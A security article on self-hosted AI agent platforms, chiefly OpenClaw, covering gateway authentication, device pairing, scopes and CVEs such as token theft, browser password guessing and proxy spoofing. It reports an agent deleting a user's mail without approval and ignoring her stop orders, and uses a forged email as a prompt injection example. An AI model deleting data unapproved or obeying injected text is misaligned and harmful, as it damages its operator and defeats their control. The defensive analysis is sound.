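# Security architecture of self-hosted AI agent platforms: authentication, trust boundaries and where they fail

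## The parts of a self-hosted agent platform and the path of a command

A self-hosted AI agent platform is software that a person or team runs on their own computer to turn messages into actions. The user writes from a web page or a chat app such as Telegram or Slack, and the platform passes the message to a large language model. When the model's output calls for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, the platform carries it out using its owner's files and accounts. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source project that the programmer Peter Steinberger started in November 2025. It has so many imitators that, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) observed, "Claw" is becoming a name for the whole category of agents that mostly run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services and can work on a schedule as well as on request.

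SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) contrasts OpenClaw with a chatbot that runs in a browser tab and only answers questions. That contrast has weakened somewhat since February 2026, when, as Willison reported, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave its own products remote control from a phone and scheduled tasks, two of the abilities that had drawn people to OpenClaw. The remaining difference is who administers the system. A company that hosts a chatbot runs the servers, keeps the credentials and decides who may log in. On a self-hosted platform, all of this is done by the operator, the person who runs the software and whose authority the agent uses. According to the OpenClaw Foundation, many of OpenClaw's users had never written code before.

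The language model in a self-hosted platform usually runs elsewhere, although Steinberger's post announcing the name OpenClaw promised users their own infrastructure, keys and data. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a design in which the platform sends the text it has assembled to an outside model provider, unless the operator runs a model locally. The record of past work does stay on the operator's machine. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because this record persists, a planted instruction or an error can survive the conversation in which it arrived and affect later ones.

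### The parts

Ruth, a hypothetical operator, runs OpenClaw on a small computer at home. Her agent reads her email, is in the Slack chat she shares with four colleagues, and can run shell commands (text commands to the operating system) on the home computer and her laptop. She usually writes to it from Telegram.

The gateway is the long-running server at the centre of the platform. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* specifies one gateway per computer. The gateway holds the connections to all the chat services, and Ruth's browser, command-line program and laptop connect to it over WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so that either end can send data at any time. This lets Ruth's browser page show the agent's progress while it works. By default, the gateway listens only on port 18789 at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. A browser on Ruth's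 home computer can therefore reach the gateway, but her laptop cannot until she sets up a tunnel or changes the setting.

A channel adapter connects the gateway to one messaging service. Ruth has one for Telegram and one for Slack. Each adapter converts incoming messages into a common format. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists the contents of this format as sender, body, attachments and channel details, with voice notes already transcribed. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 15 adapters, each with its own code for deciding whether a sender is allowed to write.

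The agent runtime assembles the text for the model, calls the model and acts on the result. A language model cannot execute anything by itself, so it produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the runtime carries out the request. OpenClaw's *Overview* defines a tool as a typed function that the agent can call. One tool runs shell commands, another operates a browser, and another sends messages.

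Skills and plugins extend the agent. A skill is a file of instructions, often with scripts, that the runtime loads into the model's context to teach it a procedure. Ruth might install one that explains how to sort invoices with the tools the agent already has. A plugin contains code and can add new tools or channels. Anyone can obtain skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions.

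Memory consists of ordinary text files in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes one file for the user's preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. A rule written in these files works only if the model follows it, and OpenClaw directs operators to approval settings and sandboxing (limits on what a running command can reach) for firm restrictions. A rule given in conversation is no stronger. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user whose account Willison quotes, told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was so large that the platform compacted the conversation, replacing earlier messages with a summary that left out her instruction. The agent began to delete her mail. She sent orders to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer.

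The last parts are the nodes, which are other devices connected to the gateway, such as Ruth's laptop. A node can give the agent access to its shell, and in some cases to its camera, screen recording or location.

### The path of one message

Authentication and authorization checks recur along the path. Authentication establishes who is calling. The gateway authenticates Ruth's laptop by checking a secret that the laptop presents. Authorization decides what that caller may do, such as whether the laptop may change the gateway's settings. Both checks belong at a trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parties with different authority. The Slack adapter is at such a boundary because it passes text written by Ruth's colleagues to a program that holds Ruth's permissions.

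Ruth asks the agent on Telegram to check whether the web host has emailed about maintenance planned for tonight and, if it has, to run the backup script on her laptop and tell the team. Someone's authority should be checked at eight points while the request is carried out.

1. The laptop connected to the gateway that morning, before Ruth wrote anything. The first message on a new connection has to be a connection request, and the gateway hangs up on anything else. The request normally carries a shared token or password, which the gateway should verify before it accepts more.

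2. A correct secret leaves open which machine is using it and for what purpose. The laptop therefore also presents a device identity, which Ruth approved once, and declares itself a node. The gateway should hold it to that role, since a machine that runs commands has no need to rewrite the gateway's configuration.

3. Ruth's message reaches the Telegram adapter, which compares the sender's identity with the list of people who may write to the agent. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes what happens to a stranger under the pairing policy: the bot replies with a short code, and the platform does not process the message until the operator approves the sender.

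4. The adapter computes a session key, the label that decides which conversation history the message joins. The gateway then queues the message and handles each session's messages one at a time, because two simultaneous runs could corrupt the history. The sender should have a right to the conversation that the key selects. Possession of the key does not establish that right; OpenClaw's *Security trust model* classes it as a means of routing and not as an authorization token.

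5. The runtime builds the text for the model. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists base instructions, skills and context files among the ingredients, and the earlier conversation and Ruth's new message join them. These pieces have different authors with different authority, so the platform should keep track of where each came from. OpenClaw does leave out memory files that its records mark as untrusted. It cannot leave out the web host's email, which the agent has to read to do the job and which will enter the same text a moment later.

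6. Before it calls the model, the platform decides which tools to offer. If policy removes a tool, the model does not receive the description of it for that turn. The choice should depend on who is asking: Ruth's request needs the shell, and a colleague's question in Slack about the time of a meeting does not.

7. The model's first output is a request to search the mailbox. The runtime runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and this time the output names the backup script and the laptop. The runtime compares the arguments with the tool's declared format, which catches a malformed request but not an unwelcome one. The gateway applies its rules about commands and forwards the request to the laptop, which has approval settings of its own. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Remote node host (system.run)*, those settings permit every command without a prompt.

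8. The agent posts in Slack that the backup has run. Slack accepts the post because the gateway holds a credential for the workspace, and the mail service opened Ruth's mailbox earlier for the same reason. Neither service receives any sign of whose message set the agent going. The platform therefore has to settle whether this request justifies the use of this credential, and whether the result may go to this destination.

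The runtime then saves the exchange, which becomes part of the text at point 5 the next time Ruth writes in that conversation.

The gateway, adapters, runtime and node each make only some of these checks. Suwansathit and colleagues consider this dispersal the dominant pattern behind OpenClaw's flaws. Each layer, and often each place in the code, enforces trust in its own way, so fixing one layer can leave open an attack that combines weaknesses in several.

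### Misdirected authority and the order of defence

Suppose the maintenance email is a forgery containing a sentence that tells the agent to send the sender everything in Ruth's accounts folder. If the model follows that sentence as though Ruth had written it, this is a prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source works as an instruction from the user. The agent has then become a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, because it can open the folder with Ruth's permissions and the forger cannot. The checks at points 1 to 4 offer no protection here even if they all work perfectly, because Ruth really did write to the agent from her own account and in her own conversation.

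Suwansathit and colleagues put this kind of attack in its own stage, context manipulation, which they say has no counterpart in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' techniques. The attacker doesn't need to run code or get past an access rule, because controlling what the model reads can be enough to produce the tool call. Jin and colleagues describe the positions from which an attacker can start. In Ruth's installation, these would include a stranger on Telegram or a participant in the Slack chat, the author of an email or web page that the agent reads, the author of a skill, and a device that poses as her laptop.

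OpenClaw's documentation sets an order of defence against all of them, with identity first, scope next and the model last. The operator first decides who can talk to the agent, then limits where it can act through rules for group chats, tool policy, sandboxing and device permissions. (Scope here is broader than the named permissions on a connection, which OpenClaw also calls scopes.) Finally, the operator should assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and should set up the rest of the system to limit the damage. OpenClaw starts with identity because, it says, most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

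The order also makes sense because an allowlist gives the same answer every time, while a language model's resistance to a clever email can vary. But identity checks don't stop the forged email, because they apply only to people who message the agent, and the forger wrote to Ruth. The remaining defenses against him are scope and the model, and scope is loose on an installation that still runs commands without a prompt. Ruth's colleagues present a different problem, because OpenClaw supports only one trust boundary per gateway and so treats everyone who can message an agent with tools as sharing its authority. The following sections cover the checks in the documented order, from identity through scope to the model, and then the commands and credentials that a manipulated model could misuse.

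### OpenClaw's history and public record

Accounts of OpenClaw's early names differ. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the project was released as Clawdbot in November 2025, and Steinberger writes that "Clawd" was born that month. Willison traced the first line of the project's README through its version history and found a longer sequence of names. The heading was Warelay, for "WhatsApp Relay", on 24 November 2025 and CLAWDIS from 3 December. Clawdbot appeared only on 4 January 2026, at first in capitals. Moltbot replaced it on 27 January, after Anthropic's lawyers objected to the name's similarity to Claude, and OpenClaw followed on 30 January.

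In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over the project. The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US non-profit with full-time staff, and OpenAI is one of its major donors. The foundation keeps the code under the MIT licence, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. Microsoft's Scout agents use OpenClaw technology, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own models and a secured runtime.

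OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 31 August 2026. The OpenClaw team credits it to 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all those the project has ever merged. Suwansathit and colleagues studied flaws collected only up to 15 April 2026, so some of what they describe may concern code that version 2.0 replaced.

GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks and more than 80,000 commits on 26 August 2026. Stars are bookmarks and forks are copies of the code, so these figures measure attention better than they measure running installations.

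Attention also largely explains why OpenClaw supplies most of the public evidence about platforms of this kind. Its code, documentation and advisories are open to anyone. An advisory is a published notice of one vulnerability, often with an identifying number and a severity score out of 10. If a flaw let a colleague's Slack message pass as Ruth's, an advisory would record the flaw and the versions it affected. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 OpenClaw advisories from an eleven-week period. They note that OpenClaw became a highly visible target while it had no mature process for handling reports. The number of advisories therefore depends on how many people were looking for flaws as well as how many flaws there were, so a short list for a less popular platform is weak evidence that its code is better.

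Several of those platforms differ from OpenClaw on at least one of the eight points. GoClaw's README describes it as a port of OpenClaw to the Go language with full isolation between tenants (separate customers or groups on one server). ZeptoClaw's *Agent Loop* describes an approval gate before tool execution and a step that cleans the results before they return to the model. ZeroClaw, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*, is a single Rust program with built-in sandboxing and cryptographic receipts for tool calls. These descriptions state what the designs are meant to do, and none includes test results. NanoClaw runs everything in containers by default and has a core of about 4,000 lines. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, was wary of running OpenClaw itself but took an interest in NanoClaw, whose core he thought was short enough for one person to keep in mind and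 audit.

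## Connecting to the gateway: passwords, tokens and the trust given to local connections

Before Ruth's laptop can receive a backup command, it has to connect to the gateway and prove that it is allowed to. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* and *Trusted proxy* describe five kinds of proof. Two of them depend on other software, one on a reverse proxy and the other on Tailscale. A reverse proxy receives connections from outside and passes them to a server behind it. Tailscale joins a person's devices into a private network, called a tailnet, and its Serve feature makes a local program available to that network.

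| Method | What the caller presents | What the gateway compares | What the caller gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token | A random string generated at setup | The string with the one in its configuration | Over HTTP, every operator permission |
| Password | A phrase that the operator chose | The phrase with the one in its configuration | The same as with a token |
| Trusted proxy | A login at the proxy, which adds the user's name to the request | The proxy's network address with a list, and the name with an optional allowlist | An operator session, with fewer permissions if the request asks for fewer |
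| Tailscale identity | A Tailscale login name, which Serve adds to the request | The name with the owner of the caller's address, according to Tailscale | The control page and WebSocket connections, but not the HTTP interface |
| Device key | A signature made with a private key | The signature with the device's public key | The role and scopes approved for that device |

The gateway handles tokens and passwords identically, and either one gives full control. If a user gives the token to a script that only needs to read past conversations over HTTP, the script can also reconfigure the gateway. This is because the gateway ignores requests for narrower permissions when the caller authenticates with a shared secret, whether token or password.

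Before version 2026.2.12, the time OpenClaw took to compare a guess with its token for webhooks (addresses where other services deliver events) varied with the guess. An attacker who timed many replies could gradually work out the token, according to the record of CVE-2026-28464 in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. A comparison that always takes the same time prevents this.

With a trusted proxy, the login happens outside OpenClaw. The proxy might send Ruth to her company's sign-in page, then add her email address to the request in a header, a labelled line at the top. The gateway cannot distinguish a genuine header from a forged one by its contents, so it checks that the request came from a proxy on the operator's list. This is safe only if the proxy is the only route to the gateway and removes any identity header the caller supplied. OpenClaw's audit command reports a critical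 finding whenever this mode is on, even in a correct installation, to remind the operator that the proxy now controls access.

With the Tailscale method, the gateway also looks up the owner of the caller's address through the Tailscale program on its own computer and compares the result with the name in the header. The method was supposed to replace the token only for the control page, the gateway's web interface, but GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026) describes versions that also accepted it on HTTP routes.

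The secret part of a device key never leaves the device. The key normally supplements a token or password, and the operator has to approve each new device once, with exceptions described below. An operator can also turn authentication off, which makes sense only when something in front of the gateway already checks callers.

### Why local connections get easier treatment

A computer on the internet cannot connect directly to the loopback address on Ruth's machine, so developers tend to assume that a local connection comes from a program the operator started, such as the command-line tool. This assumption is partly reasonable. A program running under Ruth's account can usually read the token in her configuration file, so requiring it to authenticate achieves little.

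When buerbaumer and Steinberger added a limit on wrong passwords in *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting & brute-force protection*, they exempted loopback connections so that an operator's own command-line sessions would never be locked out. The gateway also approved new devices on loopback without asking anyone. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) attributes both exceptions to the belief that local access is inherently trustworthy.

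A source address identifies only the computer that made the last hop, not who wrote the request. Web browsers and reverse proxies, both ordinary programs on an operator's computer, have made outside traffic appear local. A browser runs code from every site the operator visits, and a reverse proxy forwards whatever arrives from the internet.

### How a web page reaches a local gateway

A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents a script from one origin (the protocol, host name and port its page came from) from reading another origin's replies unless the other server allows it. The policy does not apply to WebSocket connections. The browser opens the connection and sends the page's origin in an Origin header, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection.

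Some browsers have begun to restrict access to local addresses, but the protection was incomplete when Luz (2026) compared them in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*. Chrome 142 and Edge 143 showed a permission prompt when a page tried to contact the local network, but the prompt did not yet cover WebSockets. Firefox 147 covered WebSockets, but by default only for users who had turned on strict tracking protection. Safari blocked the connection because it was an unencrypted connection from an encrypted page. For most users, a page could therefore connect to port 18789 without any visible sign, and only the gateway's own checks could stop it from going further.

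### CVE-2026-25253: the control page sent its token to a stranger

Ruth's browser stores the gateway token so that she doesn't have to type it each time she opens the control page. Before version 2026.1.29, that page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, saved the address, and immediately connected to it, sending the stored token with the connection request. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) points out that each of these steps is harmless in isolation, but together they let anyone who could get Ruth to follow a link collect her token. (RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run one's own commands on someone else's computer.)

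A stolen token alone would not have let an attacker on the internet reach a gateway that listened only on loopback. But Mav Levin, the researcher at the security company depthfirst who built the full attack, found that the gateway did not check the Origin header. A malicious page in Ruth's browser could therefore collect the token and use it to connect to her gateway from her own computer. depthfirst says the whole attack takes milliseconds and doesn't require the victim to type or approve anything. The attacker could then run commands, because the token allowed them to turn off approval prompts and sandboxing.

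The advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reproduces, confirms that listening only on loopback did not protect the gateway. A token that was harder to guess would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on guessing it. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so the program that stores it must check where it sends it. The patch made the control page ask for confirmation before connecting to a new gateway address.

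depthfirst lists all versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as vulnerable, while GCVE lists all versions before 2026.1.29. The two ranges are compatible if 2026.1.29 was the next release. The Hacker News dates version 2026.1.29 to 30 January 2026 and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

In late February, Oasis Security published a different attack, which it named ClawJacked. The attacker's page had to guess the gateway password by trying one candidate after another, because the control page leaked nothing. Three weaknesses made this guessing practical.

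By this time the gateway checked the Origin header, but only when the caller identified itself as the control page or the web chat. Command-line tools and native apps do not run inside a browser, so the developers had seen no need to check the header for them. But the caller chose how to identify itself, so a script on a web page could claim to be the command-line tool, and the gateway would then ignore the Origin header the browser had sent.

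The remaining two weaknesses were the exemptions for loopback connections. The gateway did not count or slow down wrong passwords from a local address. In Luz's laboratory test, a browser script made more than 300 attempts a second, even though each attempt needed a new connection and a new signature. Once the script had found the right password, the gateway registered the script as a new device without notifying the operator.

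Oasis and OpenClaw disagreed about how bad this was. Oasis Security wrote that any website could silently take control of an agent, and compared the result to the compromise of a whole workstation. The project's advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the problem serious but limits it to cases where the gateway was in password mode, the password was guessable, and the operator opened the attacker's page. Oasis seems right about the consequences for a victim, and the advisory is more accurate about who was at risk. An operator with a long random token was not realistically exposed to this attack, but was exposed to CVE-2026-25253.

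Version 2026.2.25 closed all three gaps. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections however the caller identifies itself, counts their failed authentication attempts even on loopback, and no longer silently approves them as new devices unless they come from the control page. Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, but the advisory specifies 2026.2.25. The mistake may come from the release date, which The Hacker News reports as 26 February. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the flaw as *CVE-2026-32025* (2026).

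### The arithmetic of guessing

The time needed to try every entry on a list is the number of entries divided by the number of guesses per unit of time. At 300 guesses a second, a list of 10,000 common passwords takes

10,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 33 seconds.

At 10 guesses a minute, trying the same list takes about 17 hours. This is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can still find a common password within a day.

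OpenClaw's actual limit is somewhat stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, ten failures within 60 seconds lock out an address for five minutes. An attacker who keeps triggering the lockout gets ten guesses every five minutes and needs about 83 hours to try the whole list. An attacker who makes only nine guesses a minute avoids the lockout and needs about 18.5 hours. The gateway counts failures separately for each address, so an attacker guessing at that rate from each of a hundred addresses would finish in 11 minutes.

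OpenClaw suggests a command that generates a random token of 32 bytes, which has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible values. An attacker would have to try half of them on average, which would take around 6 × 10^66 years at 300 guesses a second. Guessing the token is therefore impractical even without a rate limit.

The limiter has also had faults. OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* reports that the gateway treated two spellings of one network address as different callers, so an attacker could make 40 webhook guesses a minute instead of the permitted 20. Another fault, recorded by GCVE (2026) as CVE-2026-41333, let callers escape the limit on the shared password by including a fake device token, and it lasted until version 2026.3.31. As with ClawJacked, the check depended on something the caller supplied. Neither fault would have mattered to anyone using a generated token, which is a good reason to rely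 first on a strong secret and second on the limiter.

### How a reverse proxy makes the internet look local

Suppose Ruth wants to use the control page from work. She installs the web server nginx on her home computer as a reverse proxy to forward visitors to the gateway. Because nginx runs on the same computer as the gateway, it connects from the loopback address 127.0.0.1, so every visitor appears to connect from that address, wherever they really are.

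OpenClaw originally accepted that address without checking the forwarding headers, in which a proxy records the caller's original address. *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (orlyjamie and Steinberger) explains that outside connections therefore counted as local, which could let them bypass authentication and get devices approved automatically. After the fix, a connection with forwarding headers no longer counted as local unless the operator had listed the proxy as trusted, and the gateway refused it if authentication was off. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, who had found eight gateways on the internet with no authentication at all.

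Callers can forge forwarding headers. Suppose a visitor at 203.0.113.10 sends a request whose forwarding header lists the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. If the proxy appends the visitor's real address, the false one comes first, and a server that uses the first address will mistake the visitor for a local program. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35656* describes forged loopback entries that had this effect in OpenClaw before version 2026.3.22. OpenClaw now tells operators to make the proxy overwrite the header. It also reads the list from the right, skips known proxies, and uses the first remaining address.

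The same assumption appeared elsewhere in the code. A webhook handler for BlueBubbles, software that relays Apple's iMessage, accepted any request from a loopback address without requiring the password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that this let outsiders use the handler whenever it was behind a proxy. The gateway's main connection code had already been fixed, but the handler used its own check for whether a request was local. This fits the pattern of scattered checks that Suwansathit and colleagues found.

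Trusted-proxy mode, which is meant to handle proxies properly, also had two failures of this sort. In one, the proxy ran on the gateway's own computer, so the operator had to list 127.0.0.1 as a trusted proxy. Any other program on that computer could then pass the address check and send an identity header naming the operator, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains. Since version 2026.5.18, the gateway has refused loopback proxies in this mode unless the operator explicitly allows them.

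The other failure combined the proxy problem with the browser problem. The gateway skipped the origin check for browser WebSocket requests that carried proxy headers. A hostile page open in the operator's browser could therefore connect through the proxy using the operator's existing login, so the attacker didn't need to guess credentials or connect from a local address. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) reports a confirmed test in which such a page obtained administrator access and read the gateway's configuration. Version 2026.3.11 applied the origin check to every browser connection.

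### Valid settings that combine badly

Some security gaps arise even when no single setting is wrong. *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* (oolong-tea-2026) discusses eight reports that one researcher filed against OpenClaw on 19 March 2026, each with a proposed fix. Three of the problems appeared only with particular combinations of settings.

One combined Tailscale Serve with a gateway that had no authentication. Ruth might turn authentication off while she is the only user of her home computer, and months later switch on Serve to reach the gateway from her laptop. Everyone on her tailnet would then have had full access. That might be tolerable if the tailnet contained only her own devices, but a company's tailnet would include her colleagues. A warning based on the listening address would not appear, because Serve leaves the gateway on loopback and forwards traffic to it. In January, OpenClaw's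 audit code contained a rule of this kind, which checked for missing authentication on gateways that listened beyond loopback.

A second combination involved the agent's browser, which has its own control server. That server copied the gateway's authentication setting. An operator who had put a login page in front of the gateway could reasonably set the gateway's authentication to "none", but the login page didn't protect the browser server. Anyone who reached that server could read cookies and run scripts in open pages. OpenClaw's *Security* now specifies that the standalone browser interface accepts only the shared token or password.

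Containers, which package a program with the files it needs and run it apart from the rest of the system, can also expose the gateway by accident. Inside a container, the gateway listens on all network addresses by default, because otherwise the host could not forward traffic to it. If the operator publishes the port, Docker routes the traffic through its own forwarding rules, and the host's usual firewall rules may not block it. The operator may believe that port 18789 is closed when anyone on the internet can reach it. Authentication still applies, but a password that seemed adequate for local use may be too weak for a port open to the internet.

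OpenClaw rejects some pairs of settings at startup. A gateway that listens beyond loopback will not start without authentication. A gateway with both a shared token and trusted-proxy mode will not start either, because a local request might then succeed by the wrong method. oolong-tea-2026 recommends this approach, which is easy to apply to pairs that someone has thought of. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of settings, so a list of forbidden pairs is unlikely ever to be complete.

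### Current defaults and remaining gaps

A new OpenClaw installation on an ordinary computer listens on loopback and requires authentication. Setup generates a token even for local use. The gateway will not start if the secret is empty, a placeholder copied from the documentation, or the word "undefined" or "null", which a faulty script can easily insert. The audit command warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters, but a longer secret can still be easy to guess if it is, for example, the first line of a well-known song.

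Browser connections now have stricter rules than other local ones. Wrong passwords from a browser count towards a lockout even on loopback, with a separate count for each page's origin. If the control page is available beyond loopback, the gateway accepts browser connections only from the origins listed in its configuration. The operator can undo this with a wildcard that admits every origin, or with a setting that accepts any page whose origin matches the host name in the request. OpenClaw labels the second option dangerous. An attacker who controls a domain can point it at the victim's computer after the page has loaded, and the page's requests then reach the gateway with a host name that matches its origin.

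OpenClaw now trusts proxies less than it did in January. If a request arrives from loopback with forwarding headers and the operator has not listed the proxy, OpenClaw rejects it on the gateway's authenticated routes before checking the password. This check works only when the headers are present. A simple forwarder that copies bytes from an outside port to port 18789 adds none, so the gateway cannot distinguish its traffic from that of a local program. Strangers who connect this way are exempt from the lockout and, if they have the secret, get the automatic device approval meant for Ruth's own tools.

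For remote access, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends an SSH tunnel or Tailscale Serve, with the gateway still on loopback. An SSH tunnel is an encrypted connection that a user opens by logging in to the remote computer. Its traffic also reaches the gateway from a local address, but only after SSH has checked the login, so treating it as local is somewhat justified. An unencrypted direct connection over the home network is less secure, because another device between the laptop and the gateway could read the token.

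The gateway still mostly trusts local programs. It delays its replies to repeated wrong guesses from loopback but never locks the caller out. OpenClaw acknowledges that this does not stop a program that opens many connections at once, because the gateway compares each password before the delay begins. The gateway allows at most 128 unauthenticated connections at a time from one address, including loopback, but this cap does not limit the total number of guesses. In response, OpenClaw treats the ability to reach loopback as a trust boundary in its own right. Ruth should therefore not let a stranger run programs on her gateway's computer, even under a separate account with no access to her files.

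A stolen token is also hard to contain. It doesn't identify the person or machine using it, so Ruth can't cancel it for the thief alone. She has to replace it on the gateway and then update every client that used the old one.

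## Pairing devices and limiting what each connection may do

Device pairing gives each device its own credential, so Ruth can cancel her laptop's access without affecting her browser's. It also gives the gateway a record of what she approved for each device.

The laptop generates a key pair when it first runs OpenClaw and derives its device identity from a fingerprint of the public key. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth*, the gateway sends a nonce, a single-use value, at each connection, and the laptop signs it together with the role, scopes and token in its request. An eavesdropper cannot reuse the signature because the next connection has a different nonce. The signature proves which device made the request, but the gateway still has to decide whether to grant it.

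If the device is new, the gateway creates a pending request that expires after five minutes. Ruth approves it by its exact identifier. According to OpenClaw's *Devices*, a command to approve the latest request only displays it, and she has to run the command again with the identifier. A stranger's request that arrives after her laptop's therefore cannot receive the approval she meant for the laptop.

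The gateway then issues the laptop a device token for one role. The laptop can use this token instead of the shared one when it reconnects. If the laptop later requests more access, the existing approval normally stays in force while Ruth reviews the new request. The request shows the access being requested next to what she has already approved.

Ruth can skip some of these steps with a setup code, which works once and expires after ten minutes. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about how much access a phone gets this way. The pairing guide lists operator.admin, the broadest scope, among the defaults for an encrypted connection, while the protocol reference excludes it. Cancelling a code after a device has used it does not remove the device.

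### Roles and scopes

A client connects to the gateway either as an operator, which controls the gateway, or as a node, which offers commands that the gateway can run on that device. The gateway accepts configuration changes only from operators. Ruth's browser connects as an operator and her laptop as a node, so the laptop cannot change the configuration through its node connection. A device can hold both roles, with a separate token for each.

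OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines six scopes for operator connections:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| operator.read | Viewing status, logs and past conversations |
| operator.write | Sending messages, calling tools and relaying commands to nodes, as well as everything in operator.read |
| operator.pairing | Listing, approving and removing devices, and replacing or revoking their tokens |
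| operator.approvals | Answering requests to run a command or plugin action |
| operator.talk.secrets | Reading the voice settings, including the secrets in them |
| operator.admin | Everything above, plus configuration changes, updates and high-risk approvals |

A scope only lets a request reach the relevant code, which may then apply a stricter check. For example, a client with operator.write can send chat messages, but it needs operator.admin if the message is a command to change the configuration. A client with operator.pairing can approve another operator device only for scopes that it holds itself. Approving a node requires operator.admin.

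A node needs a second approval for the commands it offers. According to OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, approving ordinary commands requires operator.pairing and operator.write. Approving commands that run programs, list folders or change the node's approval settings requires operator.admin. Since version 2026.3.31, a node can run none of its commands until someone approves them. OSV's *CVE-2026-41352* (2026) records a flaw in earlier versions that let a device run node commands after only the first approval.

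### Two kinds of automatic approval

OpenClaw documents two ways to approve a new node without asking the operator. One, which is off by default, approves any node that connects from an address range the operator has listed. If Ruth listed 192.168.1.0/24, that range would cover the 256 addresses that begin with 192.168.1, which might be her whole home network. A guest's computer could then pair as a node, although Ruth would still have to approve its commands.

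The other method uses SSH and is on by default. When the laptop sends a pairing request, the gateway logs in to the laptop over SSH, using access Ruth has already set up, and runs a command that prints the laptop's device identity. The gateway approves the request only if the identity and public key match exactly. It also approves the first set of commands the laptop offers.

The SSH method proves more than an address check because any machine on the network might use the same address. A guest's computer that took over the laptop's address would fail the SSH check, because the gateway accepts only a host key it already trusts. A device key match shows that the key belongs to an account the gateway can already log in to. The gateway could already run commands on the laptop over SSH, so pairing gives it little new power there.

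OpenClaw considers the match equivalent to manual approval, but malicious software running under Ruth's account on the laptop could start a node and pass the check. A prompt would give her a chance to notice a request she had not made. OpenClaw does not accept the default setting as a vulnerability in itself. Both methods apply only to first-time nodes that ask for no operator scopes.

### CVE-2026-22172: clients that chose their own scopes

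A client lists the scopes it wants when it connects. A page that only displays the agent's progress can ask for operator.read, so an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. Before version 2026.3.12, however, some connections received whatever scopes they listed, including operator.admin. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting only certain backend connections that used the shared token or password and presented no device identity. The gateway therefore had no pairing record to compare with the request.

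NVD's *CVE-2026-22172 Detail* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.4. The score seems high for an installation like Ruth's, because the attacker needed the shared secret, and OpenClaw now gives anyone with that secret full operator permissions over HTTP anyway.

The same mistake is more serious in trusted-proxy mode, where people log in under their own names and some may be meant to have limited access. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026) reports that, until version 2026.3.31, clients other than the control page could keep scopes they had declared themselves. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53821* describes a similar flaw in the control page's connections. The gateway copied the scopes from a request header before checking any record and used that copy until the connection closed, so a restricted user could act as an administrator.

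GitLab's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) describes a fourth route, in which clients used the shared secret, attached an unapproved device identity, and obtained administrative scopes before pairing. OpenClaw now removes self-declared scopes from operator connections without a device identity, apart from a few named exceptions.

### CVE-2026-32922: escalation through pairing

Suppose Ruth gives a maintenance script only operator.pairing so that it can replace old device tokens, while her browser has operator.admin. In versions up to 2026.3.8, the script could obtain an administrator's token by requesting a new token for the browser with operator.admin scope. Averlon's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* explains that the gateway checked whether the browser was eligible for that scope, but not whether the caller held it.

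The gateway was a confused deputy because it used its own authority to issue a token with permissions the caller lacked. With the new token, the script could change the approval settings on Ruth's laptop and run commands there. NVD's *CVE-2026-32922 Detail* (2026) also lists a score of 9.4, which is easier to justify in this case because operator.pairing is supposed to be a limited permission. Since version 2026.3.11, the gateway has issued tokens only with scopes the caller holds. It also returns a replacement token only to the device the token belongs to, and only if that device authenticated with its old token.

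Other routes to the same powers had similar gaps:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) covers a chat command for approving devices that failed to pass the caller's scopes to the main approval check. Version 2026.3.28 fixed it.
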